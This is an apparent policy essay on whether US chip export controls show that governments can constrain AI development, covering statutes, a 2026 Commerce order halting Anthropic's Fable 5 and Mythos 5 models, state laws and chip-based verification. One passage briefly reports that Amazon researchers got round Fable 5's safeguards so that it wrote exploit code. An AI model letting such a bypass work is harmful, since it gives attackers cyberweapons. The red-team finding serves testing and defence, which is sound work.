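If Congress writes a control into statute, a president cannot suspend it in a trade deal, the way Trump suspended the affiliates rule after 42 days. Khawam sees this durability as a weakness. A ban reflects the threat and the politics of the year Congress wrote it, and it can outlast both, because repeal takes as much effort as enactment. He would prefer notice and review for the most powerful chips too, without the emergency waiver that presidents have for arms sales. Notice and review would let an administration quietly withdraw a sale Congress disliked.

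His argument is stronger for technical limits, which age quickly, than for the ban's basic purpose. It is hard to think of an emergency that would require the United States to send its best AI chips to China. The satellite law shows the danger of leaving limits in place too long, but an 18-month ban or threshold freeze would come up for review far sooner. For the H200, notice and review would give critics much less protection than a ban, since they would need two-thirds of each chamber to stop a president determined to sell.

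A statute also depends on the executive to carry it out. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A few days later, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that order several times. The Business Times warns that laws "the executive implements reluctantly tend to bend", and BIS is short of staff even for the rules it supports. A chip company that violated an unenforced statute would still take a larger risk than one that ignored the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. The government generally has five years to bring an export case, so a later administration could punish sales that this one had promised to overlook.

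## Do export controls disprove the claim that governments will never constrain AI?

The chip bills before Congress would limit what US companies can sell to China, not what they can build at home. People who want governments to slow AI development often hear that no government ever will, because the technology is too valuable and the competition too fierce. The chip controls look like an obvious counterexample. Whether they are one depends on which of four claims the skeptic is making:

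- Governments will never constrain any AI development.
- They will never constrain their own developers.
- They will never act in time.
- They will never keep a limit in place for long.

Few writers claim without qualification that governments will never constrain AI. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, came fairly close in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), where she thought it "unlikely we can ever establish a global pause" that does what its supporters want. National controls on chip sales don't refute her view, because it concerns an effective worldwide pause.

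Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given two reasons for pessimism. According to Quartz, his January 2026 essay argues that AI is too great a prize to trust anyone in the race to slow down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in the same time AI can go from "an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses", meaning a data center full of systems as capable as top human experts. Amodei wants regulation and sees Congress's slowness as a reason to start now.

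Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on developing superintelligence, answer the claim on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Humanity absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress", they write in *Can a technology really be stopped?* They cite restrictions on uranium enrichment, new drugs, housing and hairdressing, which every US state licenses. They think governments have not stopped AI because people don't yet understand the danger. But most of their examples involve no foreign rival, and rivalry is the usual reason for thinking AI is different.

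### What the controls on Nvidia prove

The chip controls are a better example than hairdressing because they concern AI and a foreign rival. Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, could not prevent any of the restrictions since 2022, some of which took effect immediately. Nvidia estimates that the H20 restriction alone cost it about $10.5 billion in sales.

Officials also chose to control computing power, which supporters of a pause would control too. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* summarizes a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. They disagreed about whether a pause was possible, but partly agreed on what a successful one would need. Governments would have to ban models above some limit, such as the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. They would also have to monitor advanced chips at home and ban exports of them to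 countries that refused to take part. The United States already has much of what it would need to impose the export ban.

But the chip controls were designed to hold back a rival. When BIS announced the remote-access rule, it called the United States the global leader in the field and promised to promote worldwide adoption of American technology. Anthropic has similarly argued for protecting the US lead in computing power, saying that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up.

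The controls may not have reduced the world's total AI computing power by much. In 2023 Nvidia expected strong demand elsewhere to make up for lost Chinese orders. If a US developer buys a chip that Tencent cannot, the control slows Tencent's AI work but speeds up the US developer's.

The first claim is still false, because the controls have slowed Chinese AI developers. This is a modest result, since governments have long restricted what their rivals can buy, as the United States and its allies did with computers during the Cold War. Such restrictions are little evidence of whether governments would restrain companies they expect to benefit from.

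### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against a US developer's models. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and could be used only for defensive cybersecurity by a small group of partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad, even if that person worked for Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

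Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic was defending its own product, and its tests are the main public evidence on how serious the problem was.

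On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, he withdrew the requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Bove described the result as a fragile truce.

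The legal basis was new and rather doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on a section of ECRA about emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using the model over a network as an export, although BIS had advised for years that remote access to software was not one. The military-intelligence rule applies to specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days, so the customer probably had little left to gain from winning.

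The second claim, that governments will never constrain their own developers, is false if it means any constraint at all. The US government took a US company's newest models off the market within three days of release. Mayer Brown reports that on the day of the partial exemption, another developer announced it was limiting a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request.

But the order is weak evidence that the government would restrain the whole industry. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Just Security notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some to suspect that officials were targeting the company. The order also restricted who could use two finished models, but its reported terms did not stop Anthropic from training a more powerful one.

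### Legal power over training at home

ECRA gives BIS little direct power over training in the United States. The law covers exports, later transfers abroad and the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the country, known as a "deemed export". If a US company trains a model in Texas on chips it already owns, with a team of US citizens, and doesn't share the result, there is no export to license. BIS could disrupt a company that relies on foreign researchers by restricting their access to controlled technology, but the company could continue with the rest of its staff.

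The federal government's main attempt to supervise training relied on a different law. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct some industrial production and collect information about industries that matter for defense. President Biden used it in his executive order of 30 October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to require companies training the largest models to report on their training, security measures and safety test results. The reporting threshold for most models was 10²⁶ operations over the whole training run.

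Large training runs typically achieve around 40 percent of a chip's peak speed. At that rate, training on H100s would reach the threshold after:

10²⁶ ÷ (989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

A company with 30,000 H100s would get there in about 97 days. DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, was far below the threshold.

The order required companies to report their training runs but did not limit them. BIS proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The same agency had prepared its first chip controls in about half a year and put them into force without waiting for comments. The reporting requirement shows that a president could begin supervising US developers without a new law, and that the next president could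 end that supervision by revoking the order.

The Defense Production Act might support an actual limit. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, so he could try to direct chips or data-center capacity away from training. Presidents have mostly used this power to increase production, and a company would surely argue that Congress never meant it as a way to stop research.

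Emergency powers are a poorer fit. The main economic emergency law requires a threat from abroad and covers transactions involving a foreign interest, so it could more easily be used to block foreign customers or investors than to block a domestic training run. A president also cannot simply invoke national security. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike.

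The law behind the 25 percent chip tariff lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Because US developers get most of their advanced chips from Taiwan, a president could use it to slow the growth of domestic computing power, though a court might doubt that Congress intended such a use. When Trump used the law in January 2026, he exempted chips for US data centers.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that the government could already make US companies slow down with almost no preparation. Under one of its proposals, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to run models for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A company with 500,000 H100 chips would have 25,000 left for building better models. Outside auditors with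 access to the company's systems would check the split.

A simpler version would make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would amount to a temporary pause. Another would bar them from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. These are plausible ways to enforce a limit, but the group acknowledges that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress.

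### State laws, a voluntary accord and the president's statements

States have done more than the federal government to bind US developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the order that Trump revoked. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed SB 315. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. They are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and Anthropic helped pass them. They legally constrain domestic companies, but a developer that follows its published procedures can keep training larger models.

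Amodei now thinks transparency is not enough. He wants a federal system modeled on aviation safety, with mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. His support makes it harder to argue that the AI industry is united against limits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

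Industry still has a lot of influence over the form limits take. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no penalty.

Trump's own statements have moved around during the autumn:

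- On 14 September he was still rejecting calls for safety regulation, for the third time in three days. He said a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*.
- Before meeting Xi Jinping later that month, he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).
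- On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
- By 9 November he was open to guardrails, as Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported.
- On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", his administration's term for AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.
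- After the summit he said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

The US government has accepted billions of dollars in lost sales for Nvidia, and in June it accepted the loss of Anthropic's newest models for nearly three weeks. A limit on training across the industry would cost far more. The record therefore shows that the government will restrict AI despite its value, but it may still consider AI too valuable to stop.

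A narrower version of the second claim still holds. No US authority has yet limited how powerful a model a US company may train, although the US government has interrupted a domestic developer's sales and states have required disclosure.

### Does rivalry with China rule out restraint?

Chinese developers rely partly on distilling US models, so a slower US frontier could slow them too. This counts against the common view that the United States cannot slow down because China would overtake it, which Trump put as "whoever wins SI wins".

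The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted, because its developers would have less to copy. *America First*, an essay prompted by the employees' letter, suggests that slowing US models alone might be nearly as effective as a treaty, and much faster. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each Chinese model derives from US ones. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, goes further and argues that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would pause the most advanced development. The claim about California is hard to believe, since a company could move its training to another state.

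If these estimates are roughly right, chip controls could make it easier for the United States to restrain its own AI development. With fewer chips, China takes longer to catch up, so the United States can slow down for longer without losing its lead. This weakens the objection that the controls only help the United States race. But a government would have to choose to use the lead that way, and the Trump administration has said it will not. In September Trump claimed a lead of at least a year and gave it as a reason not to share technology with China.

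The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about limits. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect, and agreed on the need for "at least minimum guardrails". Trump added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

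The only specific result came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to China's state news agency, Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. The agreement is about how armies use AI, so it would not stop either country from training a more powerful model. Neither government has described a way to check the other's compliance.

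Rivalry between the US and China has not prevented talks, even in the same week as a new chip restriction, but it has affected which limits the US government is willing to adopt. The government has placed burdensome limits on China, while limits that would apply to both countries remain vague.

### Checking an international limit through chips

A US–China limit on training would need a way to detect cheating, and tracking chips is the most promising one because a large training run needs so many of them. The chip controls have already produced some of the tools. Regulators have a standard measure of computing power, sellers must find out who uses large foreign data centers, and Nvidia's software can help show that a chip is not in China.

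None of this shows what a chip is calculating. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the developer's records of how it trained the model. A training run missing from those records would be evidence of cheating.

The AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor network traffic, and modifications that let a data center run finished models but not train new ones. The idea works because training usually moves much more data between groups of servers than running a finished model does. Suppose several groups train copies of a model with a trillion parameters and must exchange a 2-byte update for every parameter. That is 2 terabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a link carrying 12.5 gigabytes per second. A page of generated text is only a few kilobytes.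 Inspectors could therefore slow the links between groups enough to make ordinary training impractical while customers still got their answers.

Developers would look for ways around this, as they did after the 2022 rule led Nvidia to slow the links on the H800. They could compress the updates or exchange them less often. They could also use the permitted chips to generate practice data for a later training run, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors would also have to worry about what the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute", chips that a government has hidden from the agreement.

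*Draconian measures can increase the risk* raises a more basic objection. Its author, who claims a leading role in advising the federal government on AI chip controls, spent months looking for a mechanism like the one Shavit hoped for. He concluded that there were "probably none to be found" that could block only dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy. His experience deserves some weight, especially since he had wanted to find one. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer the objection by proposing to focus on large data centers, so most people would not be affected. Better verification would also let more activities continue. But ordinary companies renting space in those data centers would still have to accept some monitoring.

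Shutting chips down is technically simpler than finding out what they are doing. Yudkowsky and Soares propose kill switches in AI chips and emergency shutdown procedures for large data centers, though they say these would not solve the problem alone. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* points out that ASML's most advanced lithography machines already have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. Disabling those machines would stop production of new advanced chips, but the millions already installed could still be used.

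China would also have to trust the mechanism. It raised security concerns about the H20 even though no kill switch had been confirmed in the chip, so it would be very unlikely to accept one that Washington controlled. An agreement would need devices that both governments could inspect. Verification through the supply chain is also easiest while a few companies outside China make nearly all the advanced chips. If the export controls lead China to build an independent supply, they will weaken one of the best tools for enforcing a shared limit. This has not happened yet because Huawei's output is still too small.

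IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress in AI and to prepare verification measures. These preparations would let the two countries slow AI development sooner if they later decided to, without committing either to do so.

### Acting in time and keeping a limit

BIS has shown that a government can restrict AI technology within days, so governments are not inherently slow. But BIS could act quickly in 2022 because Congress had given it the power to do so four years earlier. No comparable law covers domestic AI training. The remote-access bill was still not law about 27 months after it first passed the House. A training bill that began in January 2027 and took as long would still not be law in spring 2029. Members of the AI Futures Project want aggressive limits on development by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, and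 their median dates for that range from 2027 to 2030.

The June order suggests how officials might act without such a law. They acted three days after a release, relying on an unpublished standard and a legal theory that experts found strange. This approach could work against a danger that appears when the public gets access to a model, but it would help little if the danger arose inside a company using an unreleased model for its own research.

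The third claim therefore remains open. The chip controls refute the argument that governments are always too slow. But Amodei worries about whether Congress will delegate the power to limit training before officials need it, and the controls can't show that it will.

Whether governments can keep a limit for long depends on whom it restricts. The license requirement for advanced chips has lasted more than four years, although officials have changed many times which sales they approve. Among domestic limits, the reporting order lasted less than 15 months and the restriction on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Federal practice so far supports the fourth claim for US developers, although California's law may last longer.

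Officials are more likely to impose a limit if they can easily reverse it. They can act on uncertain evidence knowing they can correct a mistake, and companies may object less to a short interruption. Commerce lifted the June order after Anthropic changed its safeguards, which is how a temporary safety measure should end.

Easy reversal is much less attractive when a limit has to hold continuously. A company with 100,000 H100s could pass the 2023 order's reporting threshold in about 29 days, so a one-month suspension would be long enough to train a model the limit was meant to prevent. If the company then published the weights, restoring the limit would not get them back. A limit on training that depended only on the president could also become a bargaining chip in a trade deal, as the affiliates rule did.

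Some opponents of a pause fear that governments would keep it too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett considers a future in which governments write one into law out of a broad fear of AI, much as people now fear human cloning. Belrose worries that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny. BIS's chip rules give little support to these fears, since officials have relaxed many of the rules within months. Statutes can be harder to reverse, however. A 1998 law kept presidents from loosening export controls on satellites for 14 years.
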